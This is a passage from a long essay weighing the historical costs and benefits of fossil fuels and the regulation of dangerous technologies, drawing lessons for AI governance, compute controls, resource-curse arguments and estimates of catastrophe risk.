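But their answer depends on the next best fuel remaining available. By their figures, replacing household coal with English firewood in the 1860s would have taken 25 million acres, nearly all the farmland in England. So they turn to the Baltic forests, and they admit that their estimates become less reliable the further they move from the real economy. Industry would have competed for the same wood. After 1870 the world began to burn coal and then oil on a scale that no forest could have matched, and for many decades nothing else could have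 replaced them. Clark and Jacks may therefore be right that coal did little to start the Industrial Revolution, even if fossil fuels did a great deal to spread it to the rest of the world.

The same question applies to AI. How much credit AI deserves for a new drug or cheaper legal services depends on what people would have achieved without it, and how much later.

### Sixty years of flat wages

In *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845), Friedrich Engels described an economy in which output rose quickly but workers got almost none of the gain. Allen named the period "Engels' pause" and argues that Engels was largely right about it. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent, but real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123 per cent compared with 90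 per cent.

Allen's growth rates show when the gap opened.

| Years | Output per worker, growth a year | Real wage, growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Between 1800 and 1830, output per worker rose by about a fifth, but the average real wage did not rise. Most of the extra income went to mill owners. Profits rose from about 20 per cent of national income in the late eighteenth century to more than 40 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth.

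Allen built a model of the economy to find out why wages had stayed flat. The new machines made capital more useful, so businesses wanted more of it, and the rate of profit rose from about 10 per cent to over 20. In his model, savings come from profits and rents, not wages, so higher profits gradually paid for more machines and buildings. By about mid-century there was enough capital for the new technology, and from then on wages rose along with output. On this account, flat wages were part of how the economy grew. Other historians blame bad luck and bad policy, namely poor harvests, the war against Napoleon and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. If they are right, workers could have shared in the growth decades earlier.

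Clark disputes that the pause happened. He thinks wages rose faster, and output more slowly, than Allen's sources show, which would make workers the winners of the Industrial Revolution. Allen finds neither Clark's wage series nor his output series convincing.

It is also doubtful that fossil fuels caused the pause. Steam supplied about a fifth of Britain's installed horsepower in 1800 and still less than half in 1830, with water wheels supplying most of the rest. By 1870 steam supplied about 90 per cent, and wages were rising quickly. The machines and the way people financed them probably held wages back more than the fuel did. This makes the pause more relevant to AI, because it could happen again with any technology that makes capital much more valuable before there is enough of it, even if the technology runs on clean energy.

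### Coal smoke

The smoke, however, did come from the fuel. City dwellers in nineteenth-century Britain died younger than country people, and historians long blamed infection, foul water and bad food. Smoke was difficult to study because hardly anyone measured it before the mid-twentieth century.

The Economic History Society's *Effects of coal-based air pollution on mortality rates* (2018) describes how Brian Beach and Walker Hanlon made up for the missing measurements. They estimated coal use in 581 districts of England and Wales by multiplying the number of people working in each industry in 1851 by the coal that industry burned per worker. Districts that burned a lot of coal might have been deadly for other reasons, such as poverty or dangerous work, so Beach and Hanlon also compared places just downwind of the big coal users with similar places just upwind, and found that more people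 died downwind.

Industrial coal use cut life expectancy by more than 5 per cent in the smokiest cities, including Manchester, Sheffield and Birmingham, which would be about eighteen months where people lived to 30 on average. Beach and Hanlon (2017), in *Coal Smoke and Mortality in an Early Industrial Economy*, attribute about a third of the extra deaths in cities to industrial coal use. An increase in coal use of one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an ordinary district and a distinctly smoky one, raised infant mortality by 6 to 8 per cent.

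The share of city deaths due to smoke seems to have grown during the 19th century. Hanlon, in *Pollution and Mortality in the 19th Century*, estimates that industrial pollution explained 30 to 40 per cent of the link between crowding and mortality in the 1850s and nearly 60 per cent in 1900. Part of that rise may have occurred only because sewers and clean water had reduced other causes of death, though industry was also burning more coal. Hanlon values the lives lost at between a third and all of Britain's 1900 GDP, as a one-time cost. He calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure, and it depends heavily on the value assigned to a life.

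Smoke also made cities less prosperous. Hanlon, in *Coal Smoke and the Costs of the Industrial Revolution*, finds that heavy coal use slowed employment growth in British cities between 1851 and 1911. This is compatible with Fernihough and O'Rourke's finding that cities near coal grew faster, because cheap coal attracted factories even though its smoke made cities worse to live in. Hanlon calculates that a plausible improvement in how efficiently factories used coal would have led more of Britain's people to live in cities by 1911. Britain could therefore have had less smoke without giving up its industry.

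### Did the people who lived through it lose?

Some people who write about AI draw a gloomy lesson from this history. They accept that farming and industry made later generations much better off, but say most people who lived through those changes were worse off as a result. Farming brought more food but also thousands of years of poorer health, and factories brought cheap cloth but also a century of smoke and disease. If AI follows this pattern, its benefits may be real but come too late for anyone now alive.

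Roughly 2 per cent of the British population worked in factories around 1840, far below the figure of over a third given in one version of the argument. Engels's own book gives a figure of about 420,000 factory operatives in 1839, and Great Britain had about 18.5 million inhabitants two years later. The official count behind his figure covered textile mills and missed some other works, but not nearly enough to explain the gap. The claim probably confuses factories with manufacturing. More than a third of *workers* made things for a living, but many of them were tailors, shoemakers and weavers who worked at home or in small workshops.

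The broader claim doesn't depend on this number, but the other evidence supports only a weaker version of the claim. Average wages rose a little between 1780 and 1840 while the population roughly doubled, although Malthus and Ricardo, two of the leading economists of the time, expected population growth to push wages back down to subsistence. About half the people of England and Wales still lived in the countryside in 1851, away from the worst of the smoke. Wages don't reflect long hours or dangerous work, so life may well have got worse for many people whose pay did not fall. The evidence suggests that most people gained very little for two generations and that many in the big industrial cities lost years of life.

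Many of these harms were older than industry, which is a common objection to blaming them on coal. Deaths had outnumbered births in big cities since ancient Rome. Children had always worked, because their families were too poor to support them otherwise. Londoners complained about coal smoke long before the steam engine. Beach and Hanlon's results suggest that smoke from industrial coal caused about a third of the extra deaths in cities, which leaves about two thirds to older causes such as infection and dirty water. But coal also drew people into those cities. Someone who left a healthy village for a job in Manchester and died there of typhus had caught an old disease in a city that owed much of its growth to coal, so part of the harm from older causes should be counted against coal too.

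Farming and factories are also very few examples to base a rule on, especially since they are the ones that suggested it. Vaccines and sewers helped people almost at once, and electricity and the telephone did far less harm on arrival than coal had. Defenders of the gloomy view reply that these things help their users directly, whereas inventions that change how people produce goods tend first to enrich whoever already has power. AI does both, since a patient who asks a chatbot about her symptoms benefits the same day, while a company that replaces its junior staff with the same model may keep most of the savings.

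### Deaths from air pollution today

British cities have since cleaned up, but people around the world still burn enormous quantities of coal, oil and gas. Researchers agree that the resulting air pollution kills many people each year, but their estimates differ by a factor of more than eight. *Global mortality from outdoor fine particle pollution generated by fossil fuel combustion* (Vohra et al., 2021) estimated 8.7 million deaths in 2018. *Air pollution deaths attributable to fossil fuels* (Lelieveld et al., 2023) estimated 5.1 million a year, and *Source sector and fuel contributions to ambient PM2.5 and attributable mortality across multiple spatial scales* (McDuffie et al., 2021) estimated about 1 million.

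Death certificates don't list fossil fuels as a cause, so all three groups had to calculate the number of deaths. They estimated how much fine dust people breathe and how much of it comes from fossil fuels, then applied a curve that gives the extra risk of dying at each level of dust. Much of the difference between their results comes from this curve. Most studies of individual people come from countries with fairly clean air, but a large share of the world's exposure is in far more polluted places such as northern India, so researchers have to decide how steeply the risk keeps rising in dirtier air. The groups also counted different deaths. McDuffie and colleagues counted only deaths from diseases with well-established links to dust, such as stroke and lung cancer, while the two higher estimates cover a much wider range. Lelieveld and colleagues also included deaths from ozone.

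Deaths from fossil fuels are also hard to count because the risk of death rises more slowly at high levels of dust. In a very smoky city, removing half the dust prevents fewer than half of the deaths it causes, because the remaining dust is still dangerous. Estimating how many deaths would be avoided without fossil fuels can therefore give a different number from assigning deaths to fossil fuels in proportion to their share of the dust.

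Even the lowest of these figures is about a million deaths a year. But many of the people who breathe this air also have hospitals, fertiliser and refrigerators that depend on the same fuels, and nobody has used a comparable method to count the lives those save.

### The price of a tonne of carbon dioxide

Carbon dioxide is even harder to price, because most of the damage has yet to happen. Economists try to do so with the social cost of carbon, the value in today's money of all the future harm from emitting one more tonne. They estimate how much that tonne will warm the planet, how much the warming will hurt crops, health and output in each future year, and how much weight to give those future losses today.

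The last step, discounting, can by itself change the answer by a large factor. At a discount rate of 2 per cent a year, $100 of damage a century from now counts as about $14 today. At 3 per cent it counts as $5, at 5 per cent as 76 cents, and at 7 per cent as 12 cents. Economists who prefer a high rate point out that people in the future will probably be richer and that money invested now will grow. Those who prefer a low rate argue that a death in 2126 is as bad as a death today.

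The United States has used very different official values for the cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide within a few years. Donald Trump's first administration put it at about $1 to $7, partly by using discount rates as high as 7 per cent and partly by counting only harm within the United States. Joe Biden's administration returned to counting harm everywhere and used $51, at a rate of 3 per cent. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency raised the figure to $190, using a 2 per cent rate and newer research on the damage. At its other two rates, 2.5 and 1.5 per cent, the agency got $120 and $340.

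Some economists now put the cost much higher. Bilal and Känzig, in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (2024), estimate more than $1,000 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Most earlier work compared hot and cool years within a single country. Bilal and Känzig instead studied years when the whole world was unusually warm, which bring more storms and droughts. They found that one degree of warming lowers world output by about 12 per cent, several times the usual estimate. Their estimate is based on fairly short-lived temperature changes, and people may adapt better to slow warming that they can see coming.

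The world emits about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from fossil fuels. If each tonne does $51 of damage, the damage from one year's emissions is less than 2 per cent of world output. At $190 a tonne it is about 6 per cent, and at $1,000 about a third. These totals are rough, because each estimate is for one extra tonne and not for all of them at once, but the range shows why reasonable people can read the same climate science and disagree about oil. The benefits of fossil fuels easily exceed the damage at the lowest estimate, while at the highest, many of the ways we now burn them probably cost more than they are worth.

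### The ledger

| Effect | Size | Who felt it | When | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More power | In Britain, from about 16 to 250 horsepower per thousand people | Factory owners first, then nearly everybody | 1800–1907 and after | People can keep the power and change the fuel |
| Higher output | Nearly 2.8 times as much per British worker | Owners first, workers mostly after 1840 | 1780–1900 and after | It has lasted so far |
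| Longer lives | In England, from about 41 years to 81, only partly thanks to fuel | Nearly everybody | Mostly after 1870 | It has lasted so far |
| Flat wages | Wages up 12 per cent while output per worker rose 46 | British workers | 1780–1840 | Wages recovered, too late for those workers |
| City smoke | Over 5 per cent off life expectancy in the worst cities | City people, especially infants | Nineteenth century and well into the twentieth | The air recovered, but the dead did not |
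| Air pollution now | About 1 to 9 million deaths a year | Mostly people in Asia | Now | Cleaner energy would prevent future deaths |
| Carbon dioxide | From a few dollars to over $1,000 a tonne | Everybody, above all people not yet born | Decades to centuries ahead | Hardly, because much of the gas stays in the air for centuries |
| Decline of coal regions | Lost jobs and shrinking towns | Miners and their neighbours | Since the mid-twentieth century | In some places |

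The last row shows a cost of leaving coal. *Fickle fossils* (2025) reports that coal regions coped better with the decline of mining if they had already had many cities before the Industrial Revolution. Places that existed mainly because of coal had fewer alternatives.

Adding up the rows would be a mistake. Some of them overlap. Flat wages reflect how people divided the extra output, so subtracting them from it would count the same money twice. The national life expectancy figures already include the children who died from smoke in Manchester, and Fernihough and O'Rourke's estimate of city growth already accounts for the people the smoke drove away. Other rows use units that can't be converted without putting a price on human life, and economists disagree about that price. The rows on output and life expectancy also cover everything that happened during industrialisation, including vaccines,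 while the smoke and carbon rows cover only the effects of the fuel, so comparing the two groups directly would overstate coal's benefits relative to its harms.

A fairer comparison would count only what coal itself added to the economy. Clark and Jacks's low estimate is that coal was worth at least 6 per cent of GDP a year in the 1860s. Hanlon's highest estimate values the lives lost to smoke at one year's GDP, or about seventeen years of coal's benefits at that rate. However, Hanlon uses the GDP of 1900, not of the 1860s, and leaves out carbon dioxide. The comparison also treats a mill owner's gains as compensation for the death of someone else's child, an exchange the parents were never asked to accept.

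I left war out of this accounting because I don't know how to count it. Railways and factories allowed governments to arm and move millions of men, and about nine or ten million soldiers died in the First World War. But governments fought terrible wars before they had coal, and nobody can say how many of those soldiers' deaths fossil fuels caused.

So far, fossil fuels have very probably left most people better off than they would have been without them, mainly because nothing else could have done the same work from the late nineteenth century until quite recently. "So far" is a serious qualification because the people who will live with most of the warming have not yet been born, and what they lose depends partly on how much more we burn.

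## Case histories: how dangerous technologies were brought under control

Future fossil fuel use depends partly on governments. They have limited other dangerous products, sometimes within a few years of the first warning and sometimes after centuries. We can compare these cases by counting the years from the first credible warning (one backed by evidence or a sound argument) to the first binding control (a rule that people could not lawfully ignore). Either date can be unclear, and choosing a different one can change the count a lot.

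### Five warnings

London's coal smoke took the longest to control. In 1661 the diarist John Evelyn argued in a pamphlet, *Fumifugium*, that the smoke was ruining Londoners' lungs, and he proposed moving the smokiest trades out of the city. Parliament did not make London's factory owners cut their furnace smoke until 1853, and that law left out household fires, which produced much of the city's smoke. In December 1952 still air trapped the smoke over the city for five days. Officials counted about 4,000 deaths, and later researchers put the number near 12,000. The Clean Air Act of 1956 let councils ban smoky fuel in homes and helped households pay for new grates. By then people could heat their homes with gas, electricity or smokeless coke.

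Leaded petrol took about fifty years to bring under control. In 1921, engineers at General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous, and public health scientists warned against the fuel in 1922, before it went on sale. In 1924, five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning. The makers suspended sales, but a government committee found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed in 1926. For the next four decades, most research on the fuel's safety came from a scientist paid by the industry. The US Environmental Protection Agency ordered the first lasting federal limits in 1973. The catalytic converter helped because lead destroys this exhaust-cleaning device, so carmakers now needed unleaded petrol. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average American's blood lead fell by more than three quarters.

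Governments acted much faster to protect the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the ozone hole over Antarctica, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required countries to halve their use of CFCs. It took effect in 1989. DuPont, the largest producer, fought regulation for years, but supported international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell the replacements.

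For carbon dioxide, the starting date is debatable. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that doubling the gas in the air would warm the Earth by 5 or 6°C, about twice today's central estimate. But he expected such a rise to take a very long time, and he later wrote that people in cold countries would enjoy it, so he did not mean it as a warning. In 1965 President Johnson's science advisers told him that fossil fuels might noticeably change the climate by 2000, perhaps harmfully. They suggested research into cooling the planet, for example by scattering reflective particles on the oceans, but did not suggest burning less fuel. Finland introduced the first carbon tax in 1990. The Kyoto Protocol, which set binding limits for most rich countries, took effect in 2005, and no treaty yet sets binding limits for all the large emitters.

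The oil companies could have warned people too. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes (2023) compared the warming projections that Exxon's own scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with later temperatures. Depending on the test, 63 to 83 per cent of the projections proved accurate, and on average they forecast 0.2°C of warming per decade. For much of that time, the company told the public that the science was too uncertain to act on. Ignorance is therefore a poor excuse, but these results don't show how much the company's public doubts delayed any law. Governments could also read similar projections published by university scientists.

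Nuclear weapons differ from the other cases because their main users were governments. In June 1945, scientists working on the bomb warned in the Franck Report that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race. The first treaty to restrain the superpowers took effect in 1963, after researchers had found fallout in milk and children's teeth. It banned nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1970. President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. The treaties did not stop the superpowers from building tens of thousands of warheads.

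| Case | First credible warning | First binding control | Years | What helped | What hindered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London smoke | 1661 | 1853 for factories, 1956 for homes | 192 or 295 | A deadly smog, cleaner fuels | Millions of household fires |
| Leaded petrol | 1922 | 1973, first lasting US limits | 51 | Catalytic converters | Industry control of the research |
| CFCs | 1974 | 1978 for US spray cans, 1989 by treaty | 4 or 15 | Substitutes, few producers | Early industry opposition |
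| Carbon dioxide | 1965 | 1990 in Finland, 2005 by treaty | 25 or 40 | Cheaper solar and wind power, but only recently | Dependence, organised producers, delayed harm |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | 1963 for most tests, 1970 for their spread | 18 or 25 | Scarce materials, shared fear | Rivalry between states |

The best explanation for the differences between these cases seems to be whether there was a good substitute, especially one that a powerful company wanted to sell. Visible harm doesn't explain them, because London's smoke took centuries to control, while damage to the ozone layer, which nobody can see, was controlled much faster. The number of producers doesn't explain them either. A small industry may be easier to regulate, but it is also easier to organise, as with the handful of companies that made the lead additive. The substitute for a dangerous AI system would be a safer one that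 did the same work. AI companies might accept strict rules if they had such a system to sell, but researchers still disagree about how to build one that stays safe as it becomes more capable.

These cases are famous, which makes them a biased sample. They show that an industry can keep selling a poison for fifty years and that governments can sign a treaty before the proof is complete, but not how often either happens. Adding gene splicing would make governments look quicker, because biologists called for a pause on some experiments in 1974 and the US government had written rules for the laboratories it funded by 1976. Adding asbestos would make them look slower. The table also leaves out every warning that turned out to be wrong, because histories of control cover harms that occurred.

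### Chips and uranium

The nuclear treaties worked as well as they did partly because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and possible to count. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that computing hardware could play a similar role in controlling AI. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so it is hard to hide. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, whereas data and software are easy to copy. Regulators can measure computing power, and only a few companies can carry out the key steps in making the chips. Governments could therefore keep an international register of chips, require cloud companies to report large training runs, or require several parties to approve risky ones.

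The comparison with uranium works well for the period before a model exists. After that, the ease of copying that Makrehchi pointed out becomes the problem, because a thief can run a copied model on far fewer chips than were needed to train it. A given bomb design also needs a fixed amount of uranium, while better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, so a limit on chips that works today may fail in a few years. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that small, specialised models could be dangerous with little computing power. They also warn that controls could invade people's privacy and concentrate power, which is a more serious objection for chips than for enriched uranium because chips have so many harmless uses.

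### How lock-in builds up

Fossil fuels became hard to limit partly because of what economists call lock-in, where the equipment, habits and interests built around a technology make it difficult to abandon. Unruh (2000) explains how this happens in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, mostly using the example of the car.

1. One design wins. Around 1900, petrol cars competed with steam and electric ones. In 1885 the petrol engine had looked like the least promising of the three, noisy and dangerous, but petrol was a cheap by-product of making kerosene, and luck helped too. Steam cars, for example, lost their water supply when towns closed the horse troughs.
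2. The winner improves because people use it. Factories spread their costs over more cars, engineers learn by making them, buyers grow confident that the design will last, and each new road makes every car more useful.
3. Firms specialise. The United States had about 1,900 makers of petrol cars in the 1890s and a few dozen by the 1920s. The survivors organised themselves around the engine and mostly improved what they already made.
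4. Other industries grow up around it, including oil, rubber, glass, motels and service stations, along with shared technical standards.
5. Money goes to what already works. Between 1952 and 1995, American companies paid for nearly 90 per cent of their investment from their own earnings, and banks preferred borrowers with a record of success.
6. People organise. Engineers, car workers and drivers form associations, universities train specialists, and families choose homes they can reach only by car.
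7. Governments join in. Fuel taxes pay for roads, new roads bring more driving, and more driving brings in more fuel tax.

At the end of this process, the people who would lose from a change are few, rich and organised, while those who would gain are spread across the world. Unruh treats lock-in as temporary, since electric light replaced gas and trucks took much of the freight from trains. He later suggests that escape may need a push from outside the system (Unruh, 2002). His account has no formal model, so it can't be used to predict how long lock-in should last. In *Carbon Lock-In*, Seto, Davis and colleagues think carbon is especially hard to leave because the equipment costs so much and lasts so long.

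Data centres cost as much as power stations, but most of their value is in chips that owners replace after several years. If a government decided to limit AI in 2035, investors would be angry, but few would own machines meant to earn money until 2075. The buildings and grid connections last longer, as do any gas plants built to power the data centres, which lock in carbon emissions just as other gas plants do. Because people instruct most models in plain language, customers can often switch from one company's model to another's fairly cheaply, so lock-in to one model is less likely than lock-in to AI in general.

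The risk of lock-in is probably greatest in firms. A hospital that stops training people to read scans will have nobody to take over in fifteen years if its AI system proves unsafe. This would be hard to notice while it was happening, because the experienced staff would still be there.

Governments already have one of the motives Unruh lists, national security, which Epstein also gives as a reason to free AI from regulation. But opponents of AI are also organising. The Resources article on lessons from energy policy reports that local opposition has stopped or delayed about $156 billion of planned data centres in the United States, and that more than a dozen states have considered a moratorium. It concludes from the history of energy projects that people accept a pipeline or a solar farm when they have a say in it and get something from it. Towns tolerate oil wells because the wells bring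 jobs, royalties and money for schools. The article therefore advises AI developers to hire locally and not to ask for large tax breaks.

That is fair to the towns, but it also strengthens lock-in, because a school that depends on a data centre's taxes has a reason to oppose closing it, however good the case for closure. Resources also recommends wage insurance, health cover and retraining for workers displaced by AI, but admits that the US government has not adopted many similar ideas for energy workers. For AI, these are still mostly proposals rather than policies that have been shown to work.

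### Oil money and the need for citizens

Oil can also change how a government treats its people. Most governments depend on taxes, so they gain when citizens are healthy, educated and productive, and taxpayers can make demands in return. Econbrowser's *Is a Natural Resource Curse Crowding Out US Renewable Energy?* explains that a government that controls oil can fund itself without taxes and so has less reason to foster democracy. This is the political side of the "resource curse", the idea that countries rich in oil or minerals often end up worse governed and sometimes poorer than others.

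Political scientists disagree about how real the resource curse is. Ross (2013) reviews the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and finds robust evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments survive, increases some kinds of corruption and, under certain conditions, makes civil war more likely in poorer countries. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo object in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that most such studies compare different countries over short periods. Denmark is a democracy and Saudi Arabia is not, but they differ in many ways besides oil, and any of those differences might be the reason. Haber and Menaldo instead followed countries over long stretches of history and, according to Michael Levi of the Council on Foreign Relations, found that extracting resources did not make democracy less likely.

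Both sides may be partly right. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* suggests that the curse may exist only in certain times and places, such as after the oil price rises of the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit in many producing countries. If that explains the timing, the curse depends on the money reaching the government, and AI's effects would depend heavily on whether states or companies collected the profits.

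*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies the same reasoning to AI that could do nearly all paid work. They say it would resemble coal or oil more than a plough, because harnessing it would take enormous capital, few would control it, and those few would not need other people for their income. Governments and companies now invest in people because people bring them money and can threaten their power. Parents might still want human teachers, but a state that no longer taxed workers would have little financial reason to pay for schools. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) extends the point to soldiers and officials, whose cooperation rulers also need today.

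They expect this curse to be stronger than oil's. Oil runs out, which gives Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries, while AI keeps improving. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. They would conclude that the curse was taking hold if taxes on AI companies came to provide a share as large as oil's in those countries. That makes part of the argument testable, though such a share would show only that governments' incentives had changed, not that they had acted on them.

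Norway is the obvious counterexample. It has a lot of oil, a stable democracy and a public fund worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine reply that Norway had honest officials, working courts and a free press before it found oil, and that few countries can copy that. But the rich democracies where most of the leading AI companies are based also had these institutions before AI, so in this respect they are more like Norway than Congo. A better reply is that Norway has always depended on its people's work. About 70 per cent of its revenue still comes from sources other than oil, and people do the work that produces most of it. An economy in which AI did all the work would test Norway's institutions much harder than oil has.

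Norway's oil fields also can't be moved abroad, so the government could tax the oil heavily. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) points out that AI profits will probably cross borders easily, and that countries with laboratories and data centres can capture more of them than countries that only buy the service. A Norwegian-style fund might therefore work in the United States but do nothing for Kenya.

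Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a closer comparison, because both were dictatorships that earned about the same from natural resources per person between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, which pushed Oman's rulers to share the money. Drago and Laine expect AI to remove that threat, because a government with automated surveillance and armed drones would have less to fear from a crowd. Their argument depends more on this claim than on any claim about taxes, and the history of oil can't settle whether it is right, because every oil state so far has needed human soldiers.

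One reader who replied to *The Intelligence Curse* on LessWrong rejected the argument for other reasons. The reader did not believe the standard story of the resource curse, and also thought that AI able to run a whole economy would be dangerous enough to kill everyone, which would make lost bargaining power a minor worry. Even so, the remedy may be worth adopting early. *Position* (2026) proposes taxing the tokens (small pieces of text) that AI models process, and introducing the tax while governments still need their citizens. The paper overstates its case when it describes most Saudis and Omanis as desperately poor. *Resources* suggests paying such a tax into a permanent fund like those of Norway and Alaska, and reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have called for one. However, a government that depended on the tax for its income would gain from every increase in AI use, much as fuel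 taxes gave governments a financial interest in driving.

### The coal that replaced reactors

Nuclear power is the standard example of a government being too cautious, whereas most of the histories so far make governments look too slow. In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), public confidence in nuclear power fell and in many places never recovered. A 1987 referendum led Italy's government to close the country's reactors and forbid new ones. Reactors emit no smoke, so if fear of radiation led power companies to burn more coal instead, the extra smoke killed some people.

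*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024), a preliminary draft, finds that nuclear power grew much more slowly after Chernobyl, mostly in democracies. In the United States, fossil fuel interests gave more money to congressional campaigns, and those donations became strongly associated with votes against nuclear power. An earlier version, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), reports that delays to new plants kept older and less safe ones running for longer. Organised interests can therefore push for too much control as well as too little, and a rule meant to reduce danger can keep less safe equipment in use.

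According to Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives*, three economists estimate that Chernobyl led to 389 fewer nuclear plants worldwide over 38 years, and that people in democracies lost more than 318 million years of life as a result, including 141 million in the United States. If each early death means about ten lost years of life, that is roughly 32 million deaths. The estimate assumes that countries would have kept building reactors at the earlier rate, that the new plants would have replaced polluting ones, and that a standard index correctly measures how much air pollution shortens lives.

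The total is very hard to believe. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen's *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* estimates the deaths avoided by the reactors that did run. World Nuclear News' *Life-saving case for nuclear* gives the result as 1.84 million deaths between 1971 and 2009, with an upper estimate of over 7.5 million. The world had roughly 400 reactors for much of that period, about as many as supposedly went unbuilt after Chernobyl. It would be strange if the unbuilt reactors could have saved some seventeen times as many people as the ones that ran. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* cites a National Research Council estimate that replacing all 104 American reactors with coal plants in 2005 would have caused thousands of extra deaths a year, but the 141 million lost American life-years imply about 370,000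 deaths a year.

Even the lower figure depends on what would have replaced the reactors. Kharecha and Hansen assumed 95 per cent coal and 5 per cent gas, and a mix with more gas would have killed fewer people. Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues disputed the estimate. In *Response to comment on "Prevented mortality and greenhouse gas emissions"*, Kharecha and Hansen (2013) replied that the critics had misread it, and denied assuming that nuclear power was the only major alternative to fossil fuels.

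It is also unclear how much of the slowdown Chernobyl caused. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) says the accident ended nuclear plant construction in the United States. But American utilities had stopped ordering new reactors by the end of the 1970s, after costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected. The plants they were finishing in 1986 had been ordered more than ten years earlier, so projecting that pace of construction past 1986 assumes new orders that utilities were no longer placing. If Chernobyl caused most of the slowdown, it could plausibly have led to one or two million deaths because of reactors that were never built. Otherwise, a lower toll is more plausible.

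That would still be far more people than Chernobyl killed, on almost any estimate. Anyone who wants to restrict AI should therefore count the patients who might have lived if a new drug had come sooner. The nuclear case looks clear in hindsight because researchers can measure deaths per unit of electricity, and reactors cause far fewer than coal plants. For AI, people can start to estimate the harm from delay, but they have no comparable measurement of the danger that a delay might prevent.

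## The record of past technologies as evidence about catastrophe

Nobody can yet measure how dangerous advanced AI is, so many people look to history instead. Humanity has so far survived every technology it has invented, including those that people predicted would end civilisation. A writer in Persuasion, responding to a proposal to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), describes AI as the latest in a series of technologies that includes the printing press, railways, aviation, nuclear energy and recombinant DNA. The writer thinks AI needs sensible rules, as all of these did, but sees no reason to expect it to end humanity.

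### How small a risk is small enough?

Call G the value of AI if it goes well, L the loss if it ends in catastrophe, and p the chance of catastrophe. The expected value is then:

(1 − p)G − pL

This equals G − p(G + L), which is negative when p is greater than G/(G + L). If the loss is as large as the gain, AI is a good bet as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 50 per cent. The threshold falls to 10 per cent if the loss is nine times the gain, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times the gain.

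In the earlier gamble, AI either makes everyone ten times richer or kills everyone. Measured in income, G is nine times what people have now and L is what they have now, so the threshold is 9/(9 + 1), or 90 per cent. Hardly anyone would accept a 90 per cent chance of extinction for any amount of money, so income must be a bad measure of L. People also value being alive and having their children outlive them, and some care about the generations who would otherwise have followed. L could be ten times G or a million times G, depending on what someone counts.

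A history of good outcomes is evidence about G, but it may be very weak evidence about p. Suppose, with invented numbers, that G is 100 and L is 5,000, which puts the threshold just under 2 per cent. If p is 1 per cent, the expected value is 99 − 50 = 49 and we should go ahead, but if p is 3 per cent, it is 97 − 150 = −53 and we should not. Now suppose that humanity has already taken this gamble 24 times and survived. The chance of surviving all 24 is about 79 per cent if the risk is 1 per cent each time, and about 48 per cent if it is 3 per cent. Survival therefore favours the lower risk by only about 1.6 to 1, and the average payoff so far would be 100 in either case, even though the two risks call for opposite decisions.

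### Twenty-four technologies

The number 24 comes from *Economic Transformations* (2005), in which the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar searched ten thousand years of history for general-purpose technologies. Their list runs from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. They included nanotechnology for its promise, so the historical record strictly contains 23. *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, a later review by the same economists, still describes nanotechnology as emerging.

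None of the 24 technologies has caused human extinction. If that record is all we know, the chance that the next one will is 1/26, or about 3.8 per cent, by a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Let p be the chance that a technology causes extinction. The rule starts by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance of surviving n technologies in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so we weight each value of p by that amount and take the average. The integral of p(1 − p)ⁿ from 0 to 1 is 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)), and the integral of (1 − p)ⁿ is 1/(n + 1). Dividing the first by the second gives 1/(n + 2), which is 1/26 when n is 24.

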